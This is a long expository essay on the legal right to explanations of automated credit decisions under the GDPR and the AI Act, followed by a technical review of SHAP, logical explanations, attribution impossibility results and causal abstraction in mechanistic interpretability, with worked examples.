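- With a debt of €5,000, her score would be 60 − 15 = 45.

Measured in euros, the change in debt is smaller, at €5,000 against €7,500 for income. But suppose incomes typically differ by €15,000 between applicants, and debts by €5,000. Dividing each change by its typical difference gives a distance of 0.5 for income and 1 for debt, so the income change is smaller. The lender's formula does not determine which measure to use. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice open and note that philosophers have long debated such measures without agreeing.

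### Which change the applicant is owed

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future. They think several varied counterfactuals will often serve these aims better than the single closest one, and that the choice of counterfactuals should take account of what the person can change.

For an applicant who wants credit next year, paying off €5,000 may be easier than finding a job that pays €7,500 more. Neither change guarantees the credit, because the lender may have replaced its model by then. A new job could also change another input to a real model, such as time with the same employer. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation.

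The Court was mainly concerned with contesting decisions, and for that purpose the smallest change that would reverse a decision can be the wrong one to report. Suppose the applicant has already repaid half her debt, but the lender's records are out of date. The debt counterfactual would show her that this error led to the refusal, while the income counterfactual would only show that she would have got the credit with a higher income. The lender should give her both because it doesn't know which of its records are wrong.

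Even both may not be enough. Suppose the lender instead grants credit when 2I − 3D − 15P ≥ 30, where P is 1 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. The applicant lives in one of those postcodes, so her score is 60 − 30 − 15 = 15 and the lender still refuses. The same changes in income and debt would still reverse the refusal, but so would an address outside those postcodes. If the lender mentions only income and debt, its explanation is true but omits the postcode penalty, which may be her best ground for a complaint.

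Wachter and colleagues require only that a counterfactual describe how the decision depends on facts about the person. The lender can check this by changing those facts and running the model again, without examining its inner workings. The same statements about income and debt pass this check under both formulas, so they can't show which formula the lender used.

The Court's phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" seems to require more. The Court suggests that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be transparent and intelligible enough, but it also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. On the most natural reading, the lender must tell the applicant that it used her postcode and show how a different one would have affected the result, but it need not describe every step of the calculation.

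A counterfactual, like the asthma rule, can be true of a model and still be a poor basis for a decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn.

### Later rulings and guidance

Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers that companies now face a high standard. It said that a general description of a scoring method will probably not be enough and that the answer must address the person's own case. It warned that it could fine companies that don't comply. In August 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that another credit agency, KSV1870, must explain the scoring procedures it actually applied, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

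The same PPC Land article describes the most detailed application, a German case. In 2018 a customer applied for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. SCHUFA had no record of her missing any payments. It answered her questions with standard descriptions of the data it uses.

In late 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found this inadequate. SCHUFA must say which data it used and rank them by their influence on the score. It must also explain how changes in the data would have altered the score, whether the customer's neighbourhood played a part, and why 85.96% counted as high risk. SCHUFA does not have to reveal its formulas or the groups it compares people with. The chamber of commerce IHK Saarland reports that the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse must take action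 against SCHUFA, but may choose how.

Under the Wiesbaden ruling, counterfactuals are therefore only part of the answer. To rank the data, SCHUFA needs to measure each item's influence, and attribution scores are one way to do this. The ranking would show the applicant in the example that her postcode had counted against her, if the method used was faithful to the model.

German courts disagree about whether trade secrecy limits the duty to explain. In April 2025, the Bayreuth Regional Court required a credit agency to explain which inputs affected a score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrecy was no defence (Gesetze Bayern, 2025, a database of Bavarian law). In another 2025 decision in the database, a court accepted trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the algorithm and found no duty to explain the logic where no automated decision under Article 22 had taken place.

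Much therefore depends on how heavily a bank or phone company relied on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that lower courts have generally taken a broad view. The Bamberg Regional Court, for example, held that a score can be decisive without being the only reason for a refusal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take a narrower view of the right to an explanation. Ad Hoc News's *German Courts Reshape Data Protection Landscape* (2026) reports that the judges signalled this at a June 2026 hearing in a SCHUFA case, with a decision scheduled for 21 October.

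### Explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include many systems for assessing credit. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the data processing | The provider | The deployer |
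| To whom | The person the data describe | The deployer | The person affected by the decision |
| What | The procedure and principles actually applied | How to interpret and use the system's output, and the system's limits | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Applies to credit scoring from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 13 requires the provider to design a system so that deployers, the companies that use it, can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. These instructions inform the deployer, not the affected person, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. A bank might learn from them that a model is unreliable for applicants with short credit histories. Knowing this could prevent many bad decisions, but it would not tell a particular applicant why the bank refused her.

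*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives that applicant the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and a commentary hosted by AlgoSoc argues that this may limit the article's practical effect.

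The consumer organisation BEUC wants the Court's reading of the GDPR to apply to Article 86 of the AI Act as well. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) points out that both laws use the word "meaningful" and that both rights exist so that people can act on what they learn. This is a good argument for requiring equally clear explanations. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. That goes further than the wording of Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

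The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems, including Article 13. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

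Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives it the general start date of 2 August 2026. As of December 2026 it formally applies, but only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027, so a customer in CK's position still has to use the GDPR.

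The AI Act will cover a credit-scoring system already in use before 2 December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

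## Shapley values and logical explanations of a single prediction

The Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to rank an applicant's data by their influence on her score, which requires a way to measure influence. *Feature attribution* methods give each input to a model, or feature, a number for its share in the output. The best known is SHAP, which takes its formula from game theory. A rival approach from logic lists the inputs whose values are enough to determine the output, whatever values the others take. Both approaches have exact definitions, but they can disagree even about a model with only two inputs.

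Suppose a lender grants credit only to applicants with a sufficient income (x₁ = 1) and a clean payment record (x₂ = 1). The model outputs x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 if the lender grants credit and 0 if it refuses. Half of all applicants have a sufficient income, half have a clean record, and the two are independent. One applicant has a clean record but too little income, so her data are (0, 1) and the lender refuses her.

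### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. A game consists of n players and a *characteristic function* v, which gives the value v(S) of every possible group S. Imagine that the players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the group's value rises when that player joins:

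φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in S have joined before i, and the second is what i adds to them.

Shapley values satisfy four axioms, and no other way of dividing the total satisfies them all:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one.
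- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same value.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any group receives 0.
- *Additivity*: if one game is the sum of two others, a player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the other two.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this formula to a prediction by treating the inputs as players. If f is the model and a is the applicant's data, the characteristic function is

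v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = a_S ]

This is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. For the refused applicant, there are four groups to consider:

| Inputs held at the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| Income (x₁ = 0) | 0 |
| Payment record (x₂ = 1) | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 |

Income lowers the average output by 1/4 if it is added first and by 1/2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, −3/8. The payment record raises the average by 1/4 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its value is +1/8. The two values sum to −1/4, the difference between this applicant's output of 0 and the average output of 1/4.

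The scores depend on the other applicants as well as on the model. If 90% of applicants had clean records instead of half, the same calculation would give −0.475 for income and +0.025 for the record. The lender would treat this applicant exactly as before, but her clean record would appear one-fifth as important because more applicants had one.

Exact scores quickly become impractical to compute as inputs are added, because a model with d inputs has 2ᵈ groups of inputs. A model that detects card fraud could realistically have 54 inputs, which form about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ groups. SHAP therefore estimates the scores from a sample of these groups. The disputes below are mostly about the exact scores, so better estimates would not settle them.

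### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The logical approach starts from two questions that Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, distinguish as "Why?" and "Why not?". Call a set of inputs *sufficient* if fixing them at their present values guarantees the present output:

for every possible input x, if xᵢ = aᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(a)

An *abductive explanation* explains why the model gave this output. It is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any input were removed. A *contrastive explanation* explains why the model did not give another output. It is a set of inputs that could change the output if they took other values while the rest stayed the same, and no smaller set within it could do so. It resembles the counterfactual explanations that the Court of Justice suggested for credit profiles, but it specifies only which inputs to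 change, not their new values.

The refused applicant's low income guarantees a refusal whatever her payment record, but her clean record does not, because she would get the credit with the same record and a sufficient income. The only abductive explanation is therefore income alone. It amounts to the rule "if income is too low, refuse", which holds for every applicant. Income is also the only contrastive explanation, since changing the record alone would not change the refusal.

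In this literature, an input is *relevant* to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. Such an input also appears in at least one contrastive explanation. The payment record appears in no explanation of either kind, so it is irrelevant to this refusal, but SHAP gives it a score of +1/8.

Every abductive explanation shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation, and each kind consists of the smallest sets of inputs that do this for the other kind. Programs can therefore find all the explanations of one kind from those of the other. For example, another applicant might have neither a sufficient income nor a clean record. Either failing is enough for a refusal, so there are two abductive explanations, one for each input. There is only one contrastive explanation, which contains both inputs, because this applicant would have to change both to get the credit.

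### Whether SHAP scores mislead

Marques-Silva and co-authors have argued since 2023 that SHAP scores can mislead people. SHAP at least ranks the two inputs correctly in the credit example, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example where it does not. The model again has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ is 0 and 3/2 when x₂ is 1.

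At the point (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP score is 0, while the irrelevant x₂ scores 1/4. x₁ scores 0 because two effects cancel. Fixing x₁ raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if x₂ is free to vary, and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if x₂ is already fixed.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, irrelevant inputs can receive higher scores than relevant ones. Létoffé and colleagues show similar failures in models with continuous inputs and smoothly varying outputs. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings in the many publications that used SHAP.

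One reply is that attribution and the selection of relevant inputs measure different kinds of importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up by the critics, considers this possibility, and the credit example supports it. If an applicant's income is unknown, learning that they have a clean record doubles their chance of credit from 1/4 to 1/2, so a positive score for the record is a reasonable summary. The abductive explanation instead concerns whether the record could have made any difference to an applicant with this income.

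The critics answer that people do not read the scores this way. They quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose work SHAP builds on, state that a feature with no influence on the prediction will receive a contribution of 0. The irrelevant inputs in the examples have no influence on the prediction being explained, yet they receive nonzero scores.

Much of this disagreement comes from the phrase "no influence". The null-player axiom gives 0 to an input that changes no group's average, but the payment record changes one. The axiom therefore holds, but it does not support the promise as an ordinary reader would understand it. The cancelling effects also show that an input with a score of 0 can still contribute, contrary to a common assumption.

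Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading whenever a relevant input gets 0 or an irrelevant input gets a nonzero score. These examples show that the scores can be misleading in this sense, but the definition only compares two measures of importance. It would take an experiment to find out what people conclude from the scores and whether the scores actually mislead them.

A company can also change what the scores measure by choosing a different comparison. Some versions of SHAP replace the missing inputs with those of one reference case instead of averaging over everyone. If the reference is a successful applicant, (1, 1), the refused applicant's scores are −1 for income and 0 for the record, in line with the logical answer. If the reference is (0, 0), both scores are 0, because both applicants are refused and there is no difference in outcome to divide between the inputs. A borrower who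 asks why the lender refused her rather than accepting her needs the comparison with the successful applicant.

Even a well-chosen reference does not always help. In the example with the cancelling effects, a reference of (0, 0) gives 1/2 to the relevant input and 1 to the irrelevant one. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) consider reference cases inadequate for this kind of reason.

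### Attempts to repair the scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the problem to the characteristic function that SHAP uses, not to Shapley's formula. They propose a different function, v(S), which is 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant, this gives income a score of 1 and the payment record a score of 0. With this function, an input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The function also works for outputs such as "cat" and "dog", which cannot be averaged.

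The first repair treats all insufficient sets alike. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object that this throws information away, and they propose a second method that counts how many ways of changing the prediction each set of fixed inputs rules out. In their example, a model has three inputs, and changing any two of them can alter the output. The first repair scores all three inputs equally. But there is one way to alter the output through inputs 1 and 2, while there are four through inputs 1 and 3, and two through inputs 2 and 3. Dividing each count equally between the two inputs gives 2.5 to input 1, 1.5 to input 2 and 3 to input 3, so input 3 ranks first.

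Létoffé and colleagues compared the first repair, in a tool called nuSHAP, with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured how closely the two tools' rankings of the top five inputs matched, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the first few. They report "essentially no correlation", which is fair for their network that reads handwritten digits, where the average agreement was 0.0, but not for a decision tree that classifies irises, where it was 0.84. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so its scores for those models do not carry the full logical guarantee. Low agreement shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but not which ranking would serve a loan applicant better.

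### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. A borrower might take a positive score for income to mean that more income would help, and an engineer might take a score near 0 for a watermark on an X-ray to mean that the model ignores it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that neither inference is reliable in general.

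Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A *complete* method's scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline data, which is the efficiency axiom. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, a *linear* method scores each input as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to an input along a path from a reference case.

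The user in the theorem sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to one input near its present value. The hypotheses might be that the output rises with the input and that it falls. Two numbers measure the user's success. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that

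specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves 1/2 for each, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline data include values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under test near that value with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and SHAP gives the right answer for them. The theorem also does not cover the two-input credit model, because its inputs are not continuous.

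A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in the baseline data and its current value is 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 0 minus the average output. This is 0 − 0 = 0 for both the rising model f(x) = x and the falling model f(x) = −x, so nobody could tell the two models apart from their attributions.

Other attributions are no more informative. If the rising model's output were increased only where x is greater than 0.2 or less than −0.2, its average would go up and the attribution would go down, but the model would behave the same near 0. Bilodeau and colleagues can use this method to construct a model with any attribution and any local behaviour. Linearity lets them extend the construction to models with many inputs.

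The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each, they trained 10 networks, computed attributions for 20 test cases, and compared the conclusions a user would draw with how the network's output changed when they varied the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

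They recommend deciding first what the explanation is for, and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the model reacts to a watermark, for example, an engineer can alter the watermark many times and watch the output. If L limits how fast the output can change, a test with n random changes within a distance δ never raises a false alarm, and it detects a reaction of at least ε with probability

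1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect a reaction to a single input 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a reaction to a 10-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Two queries answer the refused applicant's question. Changing her payment record leaves the refusal in place, and changing her income reverses it. Querying the model is equally practical for a safety engineer who has one specific worry and can run the model freely, but it does not help find hazards that nobody has thought to ask about.

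### Fraud reviewers and SHAP explanations

Explanations might still help people make decisions, even if they are poor guides to what the model would do in other cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Porto and the company Feedzai, is the largest recent test of this with SHAP. In the study, 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and maternal health.

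Reviewers saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four inputs that had the largest Shapley values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the clarity of any explanation. The researchers randomly varied which of eight versions of the Shapley calculation produced the explanation, and showed some cases without an explanation for comparison. The versions differed only in how they filled in missing inputs. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the fraud part of the study comes close to an application-grounded evaluation.

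None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Their odds ratios for accuracy, where 1 means no difference from cases without an explanation, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and the uncertainty range around each included 1. A modest benefit remains possible, since the range for the best version was about 0.8 to 1.7. The error in the model's risk score affected accuracy much more. When the score was further from the truth, reviewers were far more likely to be wrong, and the explanations did not prevent this.

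Confidence rose more clearly, with three versions raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. The other five had smaller estimates, from 2% to 30%, so the paper's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too strong. The three clear increases are still worrying because a reviewer who feels surer without being right more often may be less likely to ask for a second opinion. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

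The study also undermines some common shortcuts for evaluating explanations. Across all versions, explanations that concentrated more on a few inputs were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that people prefer them. The version that concentrated most was among those that reviewers found confusing. The version that treats every missing input as independent of the others was the clearest to reviewers, even though it creates many combinations of values that never occur in real data. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the usual formal measures can help with debugging but cannot replace tests with users.

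The reviewers saw no abductive explanations, so the study cannot show whether these would have done better. A list of inputs that guarantees a fraud warning might prevent some misunderstandings about the model, but it would not show whether the warning was right.

### The cost and length of logical explanations

Anyone can check all four possible inputs to the credit model by hand, but for a neural network, a program has to prove that no change to the free inputs alters the output. These proofs use the same tools that engineers use to prove a network robust to small disturbances. Each proof can be very hard because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

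The standard method for finding an explanation starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the output is still guaranteed, the input stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. Each attempt takes one of these proofs, so a network with 784 inputs needs 784. The result is *subset-minimal*, meaning that the program cannot free any further input, but a different set of inputs may give a shorter explanation. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) reports that finding the shortest one can take a number of proofs that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

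The order in which the program frees the inputs can affect the length of the explanation. For example, an applicant's score might be 6.5 points above the threshold for credit, with four inputs that could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Their effects add up. Freeing the three weakest inputs lowers the score by at most 6 points, so fixing the strongest one is enough to guarantee the credit. If the program frees the strongest input first, it can free only one more, and the explanation will contain two inputs.

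When effects add up like this, the program can sort the inputs by strength and find the shortest explanation quickly. Bassan and colleagues do this for *neural additive models*, which resemble the additive pneumonia model but use a small neural network to draw each curve. After sorting, the number of proofs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They also note that people who check only sampled points on the curves can miss a narrow dip that would reverse the decision. Following Rudin's advice to build interpretable models can therefore also make guarantees require much less computation, because such models have a simpler structure.

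Another objection to logical explanations is that their definition covers every combination of input values, including impossible ones. Suppose a fraud model gives a warning only if a customer is under 25 (x₁ = 1) and has worked for 20 years (x₂ = 1). No real customer fits both descriptions, so the model never gives a warning. Yet for a 50-year-old with a long career, the abductive explanation for the absence of a warning is "the customer is not under 25". If only real combinations counted, the explanation would be the empty set, because the output could not have been different. Many versions of SHAP have a similar weakness, since they also average over unrealistic combinations.

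Researchers can limit the problem in two ways, but both weaken the guarantee. They can check only the cases in a dataset, as nuSHAP does for complex models, but then a customer who is missing from the data may be an exception to the rule. Or they can allow only small changes around the present input, which excludes most absurd combinations and makes the proofs easier. The explanation then applies only within that neighbourhood, and there is nothing to explain if no change within it alters the output.

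*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, March 2026) uses small changes of this kind to handle larger networks. The method is designed to free many inputs at once, which it cannot do by testing each one separately. For the applicant with neither a sufficient income nor a clean record, changing either input alone leaves the refusal in place, but changing both reverses it.

FAME instead calculates a simple upper limit on how far each input could push the network towards a different answer. It adds these limits together and frees a group of inputs only if their total is too small to change the output. The limits can overestimate the inputs' effects, so FAME may keep some inputs unnecessarily, but it never frees one that it needed to keep. After each round, it recalculates the limits, which are often tighter, and tries to free more inputs.

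Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs. In the last two columns of the table, FAME frees most of the inputs that can be freed, and VERIX+ then frees any that remain.

| Network | Inputs in explanation, VERIX+ | Seconds, VERIX+ | Inputs in explanation, FAME with VERIX+ | Seconds, FAME with VERIX+ |
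|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 114 | 34 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 9 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 138 |

FAME was faster on three of the four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Even the shortest average explanation, 114 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a digit, is a lot for a person to take in, although a program can display it as a highlighted region. The networks are also much smaller than current AI systems, and the first one in the table has only 20 hidden units.

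The largest network in the study, ResNet-2B, has seven layers and classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. A single round of FAME freed only about five pixels per photograph, but repeated rounds freed 476 on average, in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report a lower average of 241 for the complete procedure, which includes final checks. By either figure, the explanation still fixes more than half of the photograph, and it may include more pixels than necessary. Its guarantee covers one photograph at a time and changes of at most 2/255 in each colour value, which are too small for most people to notice.

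## Causal abstraction and whether a network has one correct explanation

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain how a network gets from its input to its answer. A list of pixels that guarantee the answer does not describe this process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, divide the work into two steps. Researchers first identify *features*, the interpretable building blocks that a model computes with. They then describe the *circuits* through which these features interact to produce an output.

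*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two teams that explained the same model on the same task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described contradictory mechanisms. Researchers often speak of finding the algorithm that a network uses, as if there were only one. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the stated criteria. A company that bases a safety claim on one mechanism needs to know whether the same tests would have supported another.

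### An interchange intervention, step by step

A small network built by hand shows how researchers test these explanations. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function XOR, short for "exclusive or". The network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, and anything above ½ counts as 1.

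| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher thinks the network computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), with h₁ storing the OR and h₂ storing the AND. Correct outputs do not confirm this, because other algorithms also compute XOR. An *interchange intervention* tests the claim about h₂ by setting that neuron to the value it has on a different input.

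1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 0). The neurons take the values h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the output is 1.
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 1), and record that h₂ = 1.
3. Run the base input again while holding h₂ at 1. The output is now 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0.
4. Do the same to the algorithm. On the base input, a OR b is 1. Setting a AND b to its value on the source input, 1, gives 1 AND NOT 1, which is 0.

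The network and the algorithm agree. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such interventions on which they agree. In this example, they agree on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so the accuracy is 1. If the researcher had instead looked for the AND in h₁, reading 2 as 1 and anything lower as 0, the network and the algorithm would have agreed on only 6 of the 16.

This test is an application of *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition, which for a network N and an algorithm A is

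τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For an intervention i, a researcher can run the altered network Nᵢ and translate the result with τ, or translate i with ω and run the altered algorithm. If both routes give the same result for every permitted intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The researcher can then use it to correctly answer what Woodward called what-if-things-had-been-different questions about the network's insides.

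Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. To intervene, they apply φ, swap the chosen coordinates, and convert back to activations with the inverse of φ. The simplest φ leaves the activations unchanged, so each coordinate is a neuron. A linear φ, such as a rotation, can represent a variable as a direction that combines many neurons, and a nonlinear φ can also represent variables along curved patterns.

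Geiger and Icard's example is a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs "true" if both pairs match or both differ, and "false" otherwise. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match these steps to sets of neurons, but they could match them to parts of the rotated activations. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which trains the map φ to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible. A high score may therefore be partly due to φ.

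### An XOR network with 45,702 explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search systematically for its possible explanations. They define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs, and researchers can start with either one.

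They first looked for where in the network the computation happens. They define a *circuit* as any set of the network's neurons and connections that contains at least one path from the inputs to the output. They listed every circuit and ran each one on its own, with the rest of the network removed. A circuit's error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's. They found 85 circuits with an error of zero.

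They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer to find which logic gates each neuron could represent. In the hand-built network, the first neuron, h₁, takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it can be read in more than one way. Splitting these values between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and splitting them between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The AND reading fails in this network because h₂ is also an AND gate, and two AND gates cannot distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), which need different outputs. In the trained network, many alternative readings passed this check. Each perfect circuit had about 536 on average, for a total of 45,543.

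Starting from the algorithm gave a similar result. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the depth they allowed. They tested only two of these on this network, searching for mappings from the algorithm to sets of neurons under which every interchange intervention produced the output the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

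The two searches produced 45,702 explanations with perfect scores. Méloux and colleagues consider most of them incompatible with one another because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The count excludes trivial variants, such as those that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network.

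Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, at least up to four gates. This may limit the problem in practice, since large models have to do many things with the same neurons. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the only part of it they could search. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They accept that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. That seems fair, given how quickly the number of explanations grew with network size.

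### Why unrestricted maps make the test trivial

The XOR searches used neurons as they were. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
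- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Its neurons can take on the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm produces on some input, including values that result from earlier interventions of this kind.

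The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because the activations in a layer identify the input, whatever the algorithm would have computed by that point can be computed from them. The map puts this value into one coordinate and the remaining information into the spare ones. After a swap, the map must turn the coordinates back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map can therefore compute the algorithm itself, like an enormous lookup table. Sutter and Minder's team compare this to extreme overfitting.

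They also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. In their main test with language models, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has a single inner variable that records whether the first or second person is the giver. The team tried to align the algorithm with Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

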